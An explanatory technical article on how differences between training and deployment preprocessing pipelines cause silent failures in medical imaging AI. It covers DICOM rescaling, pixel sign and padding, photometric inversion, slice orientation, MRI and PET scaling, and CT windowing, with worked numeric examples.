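# Preprocessing differences between development and deployment as a cause of silent failure in medical imaging AI

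## How does a scan become the numbers a model reads?

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a scan, such as an X-ray, CT or MRI, and returns a probability of disease, a measurement or the outline of an organ. Most of it consists of neural networks that developers train on large sets of scans with known answers. A hospital's PACS (picture archiving and communication system) stores its scans and sends them to viewers and AI tools. The files follow DICOM, the standard format for medical images. Each file holds pixel data and a header with the values software needs to interpret the pixels.

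A network takes an array of numbers as input, which a chain of ordinary software steps, called the preprocessing pipeline, makes from the scan's DICOM file. The developer runs one pipeline during training, and the hospital, or the vendor who installs the product there, runs another. If the two pipelines produce different arrays from the same scan, there is a preprocessing mismatch. The network may then give wrong but plausible answers with no error message, which is called a silent failure.

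Beers, Brown and colleagues (2018) warned in *DeepNeuro*, a paper on a software toolbox for brain imaging, that slight differences in preprocessing can cause "catastrophic prediction failures", but they reported no experiment that measured such a failure. How much a difference matters depends on the step where it arises.

### From the archive to the array

MONAI, an open-source project for medical imaging AI, documents a complete example: an application that outlines the spleen on abdominal CT. Before it can process anything, software has to find the right images. One CT examination often contains several series, for instance with and without contrast dye, and a series may consist of hundreds of slices in separate files. At the Montreal Heart Institute, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe a program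 that queries the PACS about once a minute, picks eligible examinations by their header fields and copies them to a local server. For CT, a rule then selects a series, and the pipeline proper begins:

1. Decoding decompresses the pixel data into arrays of integers, the stored values, and stacks the slices in anatomical order.
2. Conversion to physical units multiplies each stored value by the rescale slope and adds the rescale intercept, two header values, which on CT gives Hounsfield units (HU), where water is 0 and air about −1000.
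3. Orientation flips or reorders the axes so that they always run the same way through the patient's body.
4. Resampling computes the image on a new grid by interpolation, so that every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) has the same size as in training.
5. Windowing keeps a chosen range of intensities and clips everything outside it.
6. Normalization rescales the values to a standard range or distribution.
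7. Type and shape conversion puts the result into the number format and dimensions that the network accepts.

Suppose a voxel of soft tissue has a stored value of 1084, and the slope is 1 and the intercept is −1024, which the DICOM (2026) standard recommends for several kinds of 12-bit CT image. The voxel's value is then 1 × 1084 − 1024 = 60 HU. MONAI's spleen application reorients the volume so that its axes point to the patient's right, front and head, and resamples it to voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.9 mm. It then windows and normalizes the values in one operation, which maps the range from −57 to 164 HU linearly to 0 to 1 and clips values outside that range. If resampling has left the voxel at 60 HU, the network receives (60 + 57) / 221, or about 0.53, as one number in a 96 × 96 × 96 block.

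The order of the steps matters as well as their settings. Suppose resampling averages this voxel with a neighbouring voxel of bone at 1,000 HU. If resampling comes first, the average is 530 HU, which windowing clips to 1. If windowing comes first, the two voxels are already 0.53 and 1, and their average is 0.76. The DICOM standard allows interpolation before or after the contrast steps for images on a screen, and notes that the appearance may differ slightly. The difference would probably not matter to a radiologist, but it changes the network's input.

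Developers seldom run the whole preprocessing chain during training. According to MONAI, training images are typically files already converted from DICOM to another format, such as NIfTI, a research format for image volumes, and most likely resampled to a uniform voxel size. The deployed application receives DICOM from the hospital, so its developer has to add the early steps and configure the later ones to match the training code. The training and deployment pipelines can differ even when neither contains anything a programmer would recognise as a bug.

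### Mismatch and change in the scan itself

Let x be a stored scan, y its correct answer, g the training pipeline and h the pipeline in the hospital. Training fits a network f to pairs of g(x) and y. The hospital computes f(h(x)). A preprocessing mismatch exists when

g(x) ≠ h(x) for the same x.

The preprocessing difference may be harmless, because f(h(x)) may still be close to f(g(x)). In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a related problem, in which the same network processes the same image but runs on different software. They count an inconsistency only when the final prediction changes, and note that a small numerical difference can change it only if the leading answers are nearly tied. Similarly, a small shift caused by preprocessing changes the diagnosis only when the output is near the decision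 threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a shift from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the diagnosis, but a shift from 0.93 to 0.91 does not.

A change in x is a different problem. If the hospital buys a new scanner, or its patients differ from those in the training data, the network receives g(x′) for a scan x′ unlike any it was trained on. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) lists such changes as corrupted images, unseen variants of a disease, and new sites with different scanners and protocols. Research on silent failure focuses mostly on the last of these, acquisition shift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), for example, concentrates on it as the kind of shift with the most direct effect on performance.

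Software engineers outside medicine also separate the two causes. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, uses "training-serving skew" for any difference between performance in training and in use, and lists differences between the two pipelines and changes in the data as separate causes. Google uses a narrower term, "feature skew", for differences in processing code between training and use.

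Separating the two problems is useful because their remedies differ. There is no reference for the array a new scanner should have produced, so the developer needs new data and perhaps retraining. A preprocessing mismatch can be checked against an exact reference, g(x), which anyone with the training pipeline can compute. According to Zinkevich, the same example should give exactly the same result in training and in use, and a discrepancy probably means an engineering error.

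Preprocessing and device differences can occur together, which makes it easy to blame the wrong one. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports a test of networks trained on hospital ultrasound and applied to images from a cheap handheld probe. Resizing each image directly to the input dimensions, which distorts its proportions, gave a mean error of 49.45 mm in head circumference. Padding the image to preserve its proportions gave 16.59 mm with the same images and trained networks, so the threefold difference came from the resizing method, not the probe. The device seems to account for the rest of the problem, since a 6.9-fold gap remained even with the best pipeline.

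### Why nothing reports an error

Many failures in a hospital are obvious, so they take up time but nobody mistakes them for a diagnosis. Over about six weeks in 2026, Kadoury and colleagues' platform created 607 jobs for three heart models, and 92 of them failed. In every case the examination lacked the type of series the model needed, so the platform rejected the job before the network ran. Unreadable files also cause obvious failures. In *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data*, Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues (2025) put the rate of such files at around 0.1% to 0.5%, even in well-maintained archives.

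A mismatch gets past checks of this kind. Suppose the hospital's pipeline omits the conversion to Hounsfield units in the spleen example. The stored value 1084 goes directly into the window and becomes 1, as does every other stored value above 164. Since a stored value of 164 corresponds to −860 HU, soft tissue and bone all turn uniform white. The array still has three dimensions of the right length and holds decimals between 0 and 1, as the network's code requires.

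A neural network multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, and its last layer typically converts the result to a value between 0 and 1, so it produces a score for any array. Wrong predictions can also carry high confidence scores. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* reserves the term "silent failure" for these errors, which a check for low confidence would miss.

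The fault would be obvious to anyone who looked at the whitened array, but nobody does in routine work. The radiologist sees a normal-looking scan because the viewer processes the stored file separately. The developer's tests don't catch the fault either, because the test scans normally go through g as well.

The remaining check is to compare the model's output with the correct answer. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that correct answers in live use are often delayed, costly or unavailable, and that a clinical system's recommendation may change the outcome needed to check it. For example, a patient whom the software clears may never have the biopsy that would reveal the miss. Clinicians' feedback helps only partly. Over 13 weeks at the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports that the platform returned.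 Kadoury and colleagues caution that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often than others, so the ratings are not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

Even a business with quick feedback can miss a fault in its data for months. Zinkevich describes a data table behind Google's app store that went six months without an update. Refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%.

### How to read the evidence

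Three measures recur in the experiments. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The Dice score compares a predicted outline P with the true outline T:

Dice = 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|).

Two outlines of 100 voxels each that share 80 voxels have a Dice score of 0.8. F1 applies the same formula to cases instead of voxels. It is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of the number of cases the network classifies as positive and the number that are actually positive. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

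AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide a mismatch. If a faulty pipeline lowered every score by the same amount, AUC would not change, but patients just above the decision threshold would drop below it. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, describe a chest X-ray classifier with a mean AUC of 0.729 across 14 findings but a macro-F1 of only 0.031. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it never reported 11 of the 14 findings in 12,000 test images. They attribute this to light training and low-resolution images, not to a mismatch, but a study that reported only AUC would have missed the problem.

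More important than the measure is the design of the comparison. Let S(A→B) be the score of a network trained on images from pipeline A and tested on images from pipeline B. Two pipelines allow four experiments:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | S(A→A), matched | S(A→B), mismatched |
| Trained on B | S(B→A), mismatched | S(B→B), matched |

Many studies compare only S(A→A) with S(B→B), which helps a developer choose between pipelines A and B. The comparison has little bearing on a hospital that runs the wrong pipeline, because each network was trained on images from the same pipeline it was tested on. Both networks could score 0.90 while S(A→B) was 0.60. Measuring the effect of a mismatch requires training on one pipeline and testing on the other.

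The loss from a mismatch has two parts, which a line of algebra separates:

S(A→A) − S(A→B) = [S(A→A) − S(B→B)] + [S(B→B) − S(A→B)].

The first bracket is the effect of the choice. It is positive if B discards detail that a network could have used, and retraining cannot restore that detail. The second bracket is the part that a developer could recover by retraining on B.

Gavril, Arhire and Iftene (2026), in *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification*, incidentally measured the effect of resizing training and test images differently. They entered a competition on 11 sets of small medical images, in which their pipeline enlarged the test images from 28 × 28 pixels to 64 × 64. At first they trained on the 64 × 64 versions that the MedMNIST collection supplies directly, which were sharper than the enlarged images. The validation scores looked fine, but the network scored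 0.568 on the test images, on a scale that combines macro-F1 across the 11 tasks and penalizes weak results on any of them. When they trained instead on images enlarged from 28 × 28, the score on the same test images was 0.733.

The mismatch lowered macro-F1 from 0.91 to 0.54 on colon tissue slides, but only from 0.40 to 0.34 on retinal photographs. The overall score with the mismatch came from a preliminary run, so other settings may have changed before the later run. Such changes can hardly explain the gap, since the overall score moved by no more than 0.014 when Gavril and colleagues varied sampling and regularization on the same pretrained network. Switching to the weakest of their three pretrained networks, with each at its best setting, lowered the score by 0.028, about a sixth of the drop from the mismatch.

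Gavril and colleagues cite a study by Doerrich and colleagues that compared networks at four input resolutions on the same collection. It found that the gains from higher resolution became inconsistent beyond a certain point. A developer who knew only that result might conclude that how images are resized to 64 pixels matters little.

Other experiments keep the trained network fixed and vary only its input, which is closer to a hospital's situation. *The LUMirage* (2025) describes one with VFA, a network that aligns brain scans with each other. VFA performed significantly better once the evaluators had cropped the scans to 192 × 160 × 224 voxels. The paper criticizes this sensitivity because it leaves the preprocessing to the user, who may not know what the developers did in training.

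## What goes wrong when DICOM files are converted to arrays?

Developers can choose a window or a voxel size, but they can't choose how to read a DICOM header. On CT and X-ray images, each header field has one correct reading. Programs still get fields wrong, because one that ignores a field may work on every file its developer tried and then fail on the first file with an unusual value. MRI and PET are harder because the correct reading can depend on fields that only the scanner's manufacturer defines.

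### Rescale slope and intercept

As a formula, the conversion to Hounsfield units is

HU = slope × stored value + intercept.

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1024, a stored value of 1064 is soft tissue at 40 HU, and a stored value of 24 is air at −1000 HU. If the pipeline then clips the values to the range from −160 to 240 HU, which suits the abdominal organs, and maps that range to 0 to 1, soft tissue becomes 0.50 and air becomes 0.

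If the software skips the intercept, soft tissue saturates to white, as in the spleen example. Air, which is stored as 24, falls inside the range and becomes (24 + 160) / 400 = 0.46, almost the value that soft tissue should have. Other windows give similar results. *CT-VDETR* (2026), which describes a system for finding injuries on abdominal CT, clips to the range from −100 to 300 HU. Without the intercept, air would become 0.31, close to the 0.35 that soft tissue at 40 HU should have.

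The opposite mistake is to add the intercept twice. *SliceWorld* (2026), on a system that writes reports from CT scans, uses a public collection called CT-RATE, whose NIfTI files already hold Hounsfield units. Its code therefore reads the values as they are and applies no slope or intercept. That is correct for CT-RATE, but the same code would be wrong on a hospital's DICOM files, which usually need the conversion. A developer who noticed this and added the conversion for every input would then spoil the files that had already gone through it. With the window from −160 to 240 HU, the array values would be:

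| Tissue (stored value) | Correct conversion | Intercept left out | Intercept added twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air (24) | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Soft tissue (1064) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Dense bone (2024) | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |

According to Innolitics' *Medical Imaging AI/ML Engineering Guide* (2025), some scanners and PACS export DICOM CT slices already in Hounsfield units, while others export uncalibrated values with a slope and intercept for converting them. The guide's sample code assumes a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 when the header lacks these fields. This works if the file already holds Hounsfield units but is wrong if other software dropped the fields from a file of uncalibrated values, and the code raises no error in either case.

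### Signed values and padding

Sixteen bits can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535 or, if one bit serves as the sign, from −32,768 to 32,767. A header field called Pixel Representation specifies which range applies. In an example from Innolitics, software reads a voxel at −1000 HU as unsigned, and its value becomes 65,536 − 1000 = 64,536.

In a file that stores Hounsfield units directly, reading signed values as unsigned affects only the negative values. After clipping, air, lung and fat turn white, while water and most soft tissue keep their correct grey. The reverse error, treating unsigned 12-bit values as signed, lowers every value from 2,048 upwards by 4,096. With an intercept of −1,024, dense bone stored as 2,100 (1,076 HU) becomes −1,996, which converts to −3,020 HU, so the bone turns black while the organs around it look normal.

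Padding causes a different problem because it isn't part of the scan. A CT scanner typically reconstructs a circular area, so the corners of the square image have to be filled with some value. In a collection that *RIQE* (2026) uses to build a statistical reference model of CT images, scans from GE machines have 55,772 pixels per slice at −3024 HU outside the reconstructed area. These make up 21.3% of the slice, close to the 21.5% of a square that lies outside its inscribed circle. The Siemens scans have none. A value of −3024 HU has no physical meaning, since air is at −1000 HU. It probably arose when software added an intercept of −1024 to a stored value of −2000.

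Whether padding matters depends on the later steps. A fixed window clips −3024 HU to the same value as air, but if a pipeline scales each image to 0–1 using that image's own minimum and maximum, padding can substantially change tissue values. If the true values run from −1000 to 1000 HU, soft tissue at 40 HU becomes 0.52. With padding at −3024 HU, the same tissue becomes 0.76.

Clipping doesn't entirely remove the problem of padding. *RIQE* clips at −1000 HU, but a fifth of every GE slice would still have no texture. The comparison would then show a difference between manufacturers that comes only from how the padding is filled, and a researcher might well blame the scanners. To avoid this, *RIQE* uses only patches that lie wholly inside the reconstructed area and at least 90% inside the body. Innolitics recommends leaving padding out of the rescaling, although one code sample in its guide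 rescales every pixel.

### Inverted brightness

The photometric interpretation field determines whether low values are white (MONOCHROME1) or black (MONOCHROME2). To convert an unsigned image with B bits per pixel from one to the other, software replaces each stored value v with

v′ = 2^B − 1 − v.

The DICOM field Photometric Interpretation specifies whether low pixel values should appear bright (MONOCHROME1) or dark (MONOCHROME2). If a network was trained on images where high values are bright, software must invert MONOCHROME1 images before passing them to it. In a 12-bit MONOCHROME1 X-ray, for example, bone might have a stored value of 300, which inversion changes to 3795 (4095 − 300). Software that ignores the field skips this step and passes the network a negative of the X-ray, with dark bones and bright lungs.

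Nagarajan and Venkatapathy included this inversion, along with rescaling and windowing, in the DICOM reader for MIRROR, their chest X-ray system. They warn that if any of the three steps is skipped, a model will silently be trained on images that no radiologist would recognise. Their results don't show how much skipping a step would reduce accuracy, because they trained and tested the classifier on ChestMNIST, a collection of small images that had already been converted.

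Orthanc, a widely used open-source server that stores and distributes DICOM images, has made this mistake. Jodogne (2017), in *Bad interpretation of photometric interpretation "MONOCHROME1"*, reported that Orthanc treated MONOCHROME1 and MONOCHROME2 as synonyms. The bug report dates from March 2017 and the fix from June. In the meantime, Jodogne suggested that users press the "invert contrast" button in Orthanc's viewer. That workaround is easy for a radiologist viewing the image, but it doesn't help an AI tool that takes its images directly from such a server.

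The report comes with two sample images that both have a white background in the raw data. The background should be black in the MONOCHROME1 chest X-ray but stay white in the MONOCHROME2 image, so software can't reliably guess the polarity from background brightness and has to read the header.

The header must also match the converted pixels. Innolitics' sample code inverts the pixels and then changes the field to MONOCHROME2. If a program inverted the pixels but left the field unchanged, the next program would invert them again and restore the negative. The guide advises against inverting padding, so that later software can still recognise it by the value given in the header. But padding with the highest stored value, which is black in a MONOCHROME1 image, then becomes white in the converted image unless a later step masks it.

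### A bone age model on altered X-rays

Researchers at the University of Maryland tested how the 16Bit model, a finished product that estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, responds to inverted, rotated and otherwise altered images. The model had won a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test, which the team had published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. The researchers sent the model 1,425 images from the competition and 1,202 from another public collection, the Digital Hand Atlas, first unaltered and then after scripted changes.

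The model performed about equally well on unaltered images from the competition and from the Digital Hand Atlas. The changes tested included rotations, flips, inverted pixels, lower resolution, different brightness or contrast, and an added marker of the kind that labels the left or right hand. *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary of the published paper, reports that 15 of the 21 transformations significantly increased the average error. Horizontal flips, contrast changes and an "L" marker made no significant difference on the competition images but raised the error on the Digital Hand Atlas. Santomartino and colleagues list pixel inversion, brightness and contrast changes, and downsampling among the changes that the model could not handle reliably.

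AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a report from the conference where the team first presented the work, says that turning the image upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months. The average predicted age fell from 135.2 to 97.8 months, or from about eleven years to about eight. Eight is an ordinary age for a child, so the number alone would not alert a doctor. Clinically significant errors, which would change whether a child's development counts as normal, delayed or advanced, rose by 30%.

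It is less clear how often a hospital would produce such images, as a representative of 16Bit pointed out at the conference. Santomartino conceded that some of the changes were extreme, but said that rotated and oversaturated images are not uncommon in practice and that milder changes also raised the error. An inverted image is a realistic software fault, as the Orthanc bug shows. A rotated image may only mean that somebody placed the hand or the detector differently, which changes the scan rather than its processing. The test also covers only one model, which is no longer publicly available.

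Another network's results suggest that this weakness isn't inherent in the task. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a bone age network trained on images with extensive artificial variation. The network's average error was 5.6 months on validation images with the same kinds of variation. That result doesn't show how accurate the network would be on images with a fault that its developers had left out of training.

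### Slice order and left-right orientation

The obvious field for putting the slices of a series in order is the instance number, but Innolitics warns that it need not follow the anatomy, and recommends the fields for position and orientation. If r and c are the directions of the image's rows and columns in the patient's body, and p is the position of the slice, then its place along the stack is

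d = (r × c) · p.

The guide's sample code sorts only by the head-to-foot coordinate of p. This gives the same order for horizontal slices. The sorting fails in a sagittal series, whose slices run parallel to the midline of the body, because that coordinate is nearly the same for every slice.

A reversed stack is hard to spot because each slice looks normal, but the volume is a mirror image of the patient that no rotation can correct. A network that processes one slice at a time would give the same output for each slice, but a three-dimensional network would receive a body with the liver on the wrong side. Confusing DICOM and NIfTI coordinates instead rotates the patient by 180° around the long axis of the body. DICOM coordinates increase towards the patient's left and back, and NIfTI coordinates towards the right and front, so a converter must change the signs of both axes.

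Research centres with experienced staff have made such mistakes. *Toward uniform implementation of parametric map Digital Imaging and Communication in Medicine* compares maps of the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), an MRI measure of how freely water moves in tissue, that several sites computed with their own software. Three of the programs reversed the slice order on one dataset each, and a fourth assigned wrong slice locations. All the maps opened in a hospital viewer except those from one of the three programs that reversed slices, which used an unusual 32-bit format. The reversed maps from the other two programs looked usable.

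Some file formats make the error more likely because they hold no orientation information. In *Multisite concordance of apparent diffusion coefficient measurements*, a central laboratory received maps in five formats, including DICOM, NIfTI and MATLAB files. For formats without orientation data, its software had to infer the slice order and reverse it if needed to match the source images. A hospital's AI tool can't make this comparison if it receives only the converted file.

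Left-right errors can harm a patient without changing a network's score. MIRROR, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy's system, labels the location of each finding by its position in the image, following the radiological convention that the patient's right side appears on the viewer's left. If an earlier step has flipped the image, MIRROR could correctly detect a collapsed lung but report it on the wrong side. A study that measured only AUC would miss this error.

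### MRI signal values

MRI has no equivalent of Hounsfield units. The signal depends on the scanner and its settings, and manufacturers differ in how they store it. Philips scanners stretch the values of each series to make good use of the available storage range. The factors for undoing this are partly in private fields, which a manufacturer defines for its own use:

display value = rescale slope × stored value + rescale intercept

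measured signal = (stored value − scale intercept) / scale slope.

The rescale fields are part of the DICOM standard, but the scale slope and scale intercept are private fields, so software that follows only the standard gets the display value instead of the measured signal.

Chenevert, Malyarenko and colleagues (2014), in *Errors in Quantitative Image Analysis due to Platform-Dependent Image Scaling*, tested whether analysis software took this into account. They scanned three containers of liquid ten times on each of four scanners. They kept two containers the same throughout and replaced the third with increasingly strong solutions of a contrast agent, to make the scanner change its scale. Eight research centres then measured the brightness of each container with 13 software tools, including commercial packages and the free programs ImageJ, OsiriX and 3D Slicer.

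All 13 tools failed on the Philips images. With one representative tool, the two unchanged containers appeared to change by more than 80%. The same tools gave correct results on images from GE and Siemens scanners, which didn't rescale their values. When the researchers modified three of the tools to undo the Philips scaling, the false changes disappeared, so the scanner's measurements were sound.

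Chenevert and colleagues stress that the error arises only when software compares different series, since the scale is constant within each one. This limits the risk for AI, because a missing scale factor cancels out if the pipeline divides each series by its own average. A network that compares scans from before and after a contrast injection is more vulnerable, because the injection also changes the signal and a scaling error looks just like a real change. None of the 13 tools was a neural network, and the study measured brightness rather than diagnoses.

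Errors were easier to measure for the ADC, a physical quantity, because ice water has a known diffusion coefficient, which should appear as 1100 in a Philips map. Of the 16 tools, counting modified versions, 11 returned about that value and four returned about 567 because they did not apply the rescale slope of 1.95. The last, a modified version of 3D Slicer, returned 10,436 because it applied the correction for the measured signal. That correction is right for ordinary Philips images, but this map needed only the standard slope, so a single rule for each manufacturer is not enough.

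The rescale slope can vary within one series. *Evaluation of Apparent Diffusion Coefficient Repeatability and Reproducibility for Preclinical MRIs*, a comparison of scanners for animal research, found that on one system the slope varied by about 50% with slice number. Ignoring the slope probably caused that site's diffusion values to jump from slice to slice.

*ASL-BIDS, the brain imaging data structure extension for arterial spin labeling* warns that default anonymization of DICOM files may remove scaling factors from private fields. The paper sets out a file standard for arterial spin labeling, an MRI method that measures blood flow in the brain. Developers usually train on anonymized scans and hospitals often process the originals, so identical code could scale the two differently. The standard calls for applying all scaling during file conversion and keeping no record of the factors,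 so that no later program can apply them again.

### Uptake values in PET

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, for instance in a tumour. Doctors and researchers compare patients by the standardized uptake value (SUV), which relates the activity in a voxel to the patient's weight and the dose:

SUV = activity concentration × body weight / dose.

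The activity is in becquerels per millilitre, the weight in grams and the dose in becquerels. The activity and the dose must refer to the same moment, because the tracer decays. Suppose a patient of 70 kg receives 350 million becquerels of a fluorine-18 tracer an hour before the scan, and a voxel measures 5,000 becquerels per millilitre at the start of the scan. By then about 68% of the dose remains, and the SUV is 1.46. Software that used the original dose would report 1.00.

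Vácha, Hofheinz and colleagues, in a manual for the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), examined the headers of 3,106 PET series. The rescale slope differed in every slice in 54.7% of the series. In another 12.6% it was nearly constant, and the exceptions were typically the slices with the highest uptake, such as those through a tumour. A program that applied the first slice's slope to the whole of a nearly constant series would convert most slices correctly but produce wrong values in the high-uptake slices, which matter most.

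The units vary as well. Most series give becquerels per millilitre, but 152 of the 273 Philips series give counts, which need a private conversion factor, and ten of those have no factor. In 45 series the recorded dose was so low that somebody had probably entered it in megabecquerels. Software that read it as becquerels would make every SUV a million times too high. Checking the range of the output would easily catch an error of that size, unless the pipeline had already clipped the values, setting both tumour and healthy tissue to 1.

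The hardest part of calculating the standardized uptake value (SUV) is finding the reference time for the decay correction, because no single field gives it reliably for all manufacturers. Many programs probably use the standard series time, but other software may change it after the scan. In GE series that also had a private field with the original time, Vácha and colleagues found that the two times differed in 14.6% of slices, by a median of 7,150 seconds. Fluorine-18 has a half-life of about 6,590 seconds, so a 7,150-second error would roughly double or halve the SUV.

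Commercial software packages can give different standardized uptake values (SUVs) for the same PET scan. *PET/CT Digital Reference Object Threshold Analysis* (Pierce, Elston and colleagues, 2013) describes a test with a digital reference object, a synthetic scan with known SUVs. Users opened it on 22 workstations, each with a different software package or version, from 13 vendors. The published results cover 21 packages at 16 sites. Errors in the mean SUV of one region ranged from −1.6% to 100%, and errors in the maximum SUV of a single bright voxel ranged from −37.8% to 0%. Every package had the same file, so the scanner could not have caused the differences. Some may come from how users drew the regions or how the software interpolated between voxels, rather than from the conversion to SUV.

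According to Vácha and colleagues, earlier reference objects tested only the most common combination of units and decay correction. Their new set covers rarer cases, including slopes that vary by slice, Philips counts and doses in the wrong unit. The stored values and headers differ between objects, but correct software should always calculate an SUV of 4.00 in the hot sphere, 0.20 in the cold sphere and 1.00 in the background.

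Another approach is to do the calculation once and store the result. In *DICOM for quantitative imaging biomarker development*, a project on head and neck cancer used a standard DICOM object called a Real World Value Mapping to record the SUV factor, its units and the images it applies to. The original scans stayed unchanged, and later programs could look up the factor instead of recalculating it from the weight, dose and times.

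## How much do bit depth and windowing change a model's input?

Each pixel in a CT scan can take about 4,000 values, while an ordinary computer image has 256 grey levels. Radiologists and AI developers both use windowing, which limits the scan to a narrower range of values, to bring out the differences that matter for the task. Developers can choose the window, but the hospital then has to use the same one.

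### The windowing formula

A window has a centre c and a width w. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), the part of the DICOM standard that defines header fields, gives a default rule for turning a value x into an output y. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is

y = (x − (c − 0.5)) / (w − 1) + 0.5,

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The 0.5 and the 1 are there for whole numbers: a window with centre 40 and width 80 covers exactly 80 of them, from 0 to 79 HU. Many programmers use a simpler version, which the standard calls LINEAR_EXACT:

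y = (x − c) / w + 0.5.

Confusing the default rule with the simpler one does little harm. At 60 HU, the default rule gives 0.759 and the simpler one gives 0.750, a difference of about two grey levels out of 255. With a window width of 400, the difference is less than one grey level.

A third option, SIGMOID, replaces the straight line with an S-shaped curve:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − c) / w)).

A SIGMOID window never reaches full black or white. With centre 40 and width 80, it maps water at 0 HU to 0.12 and a voxel at 100 HU to 0.95, where a linear window would give 0 and 1. Curved mappings matter mostly for X-rays, since digital detectors record a very wide range of intensities, as NEMA's *DICOM PS3.17 2026c* (2026) explains. The standard forbids using a SIGMOID window's centre and width to apply a linear mapping, but software that reads those two fields and ignores the one naming the function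 will do so without raising an error.

### Where the window comes from

A pipeline can take its window from the file header, from a constant in the developer's code or from a viewer's preset.

The header can list several pairs of window centre and width, which the standard treats as alternative views. A head CT might list a brain window first and a bone window second. Code that always takes the first pair to get the brain window would select the wrong one if a scanner listed them in the opposite order. If the header has neither a window nor a lookup table, the standard's rule is to leave the values unchanged, so a network trained on windowed images would receive the full range. A hospital may also change its default windows to suit its radiologists, who have no reason to consider the AI tool.

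A fixed window avoids these problems, but whoever rebuilds the pipeline in the hospital may use a different one. In *DLLabelsCT*, Mustonen, Isosalo and colleagues (2024) describe software that outlines the pancreas on CT, for which they windowed the scans with centre 50 and width 400. The organ is a poor guide to the right window. In *Random Window Augmentations for Deep Learning Robustness in CT*, Østmo, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2025) note that the range varies a lot between models, including between models for liver tumours.

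Windows with the same name can also have different settings. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) uses a mediastinal window, for the soft tissue in the middle of the chest, with centre 40 and width 400. In *RadAgent* (2026), an AI agent that interprets chest CT by calling software tools, the mediastinum preset has centre 50 and width 350. Fat at −100 HU becomes 0.15 with the first window and 0.07 with the second. For bone, *SliceWorld* uses centre 400 and *RadAgent* uses centre 300, both with width 1500, which shifts every unclipped value by 17 grey levels. All three projects use the same lung window, with centre −600 and width 1500.

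Presets can also vary from one case to the next. RadAgent's windowing tool offers lung, bone, abdomen and mediastinum presets and can save the result as 8-bit images. The agent may pass these images to another model that answers questions about them, so that model's input depends on which preset the agent picked.

### Blood and brain in the wrong window

Fresh blood in the head measures about 60 HU and brain tissue about 30 HU. A narrow window with centre 40 and width 80 separates them well, which is why it suits a network that looks for bleeding. Suppose the hospital's pipeline uses width 400 instead, or no window at all. By the simpler formula, the network receives:

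| Tissue | Centre 40, width 80 | Centre 40, width 400 | Full range of 4,096 HU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (0 HU) | 0 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| Brain (30 HU) | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.257 |
| Blood (60 HU) | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.265 |
| Difference between blood and brain | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

The wider window cuts the difference between blood and brain to a fifth and changes which tissue each input value represents. In training, an input of 0.55 came from tissue at 44 HU, so blood, which now has that value, looks like slightly dense brain. Water, now at 0.40, also looks like brain, so the fluid-filled spaces inside the head seem to disappear. A radiologist would see a flat, grey but recognisable head CT and could adjust the window, which the network cannot do.

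In the opposite case, a network trained with width 400 receives images with width 80. Blood becomes 0.75, which corresponded to 140 HU in training, a plausible value for a vessel filled with contrast dye. Everything above 80 HU becomes the same white, and no later step can recover the differences.

An early test of GPT-4 on CT images of brain haemorrhage suggests how much such models depend on contrast, although it did not vary the window. In *Using Natural Language Processing (GPT-4) for Computed Tomography Image Analysis*, the model scored 86.9% for how completely it identified bleeding inside the brain but only 37.3% for chronic subdural haemorrhage, which is old blood on the brain's surface. The paper attributes the low score to old blood having nearly the same CT value as brain. Too wide a window similarly reduces the contrast between fresh blood and brain.

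The drawback of a narrow window is that it magnifies real differences between scans. A shift of 10 HU moves the input by 0.125 with width 80 but by only 0.025 with width 400. Such shifts are common after an injection of contrast dye, which brightens the liver by at least 50 HU about a minute later. The exact amount depends on the patient and the timing. *Stochastic Tissue Window Normalization of Deep Learning on CT* (2019) reports tests of networks that outline abdominal organs on scans from six datasets. A fixed soft-tissue window worked well when the test scans came from the same scanner and population as the training scans. On scans with different contrast or disease, networks trained with randomly varied windows generally did better. The pipeline was the same in training and testing, so the mismatch came from the scans rather than the preprocessing.

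### What 8 bits leave out

Converting a range of 4,096 HU to 8 bits puts 16 HU into each of the 256 grey levels. Tissues at 33 and 46 HU then get the same grey level, and blood and brain are only about two levels apart. With a 400 HU window, each level covers about 1.6 HU, and blood and brain are 19 levels apart. A window of 256 HU or less loses nothing inside its range if the scan stores whole numbers, because each HU value can have its own grey level.

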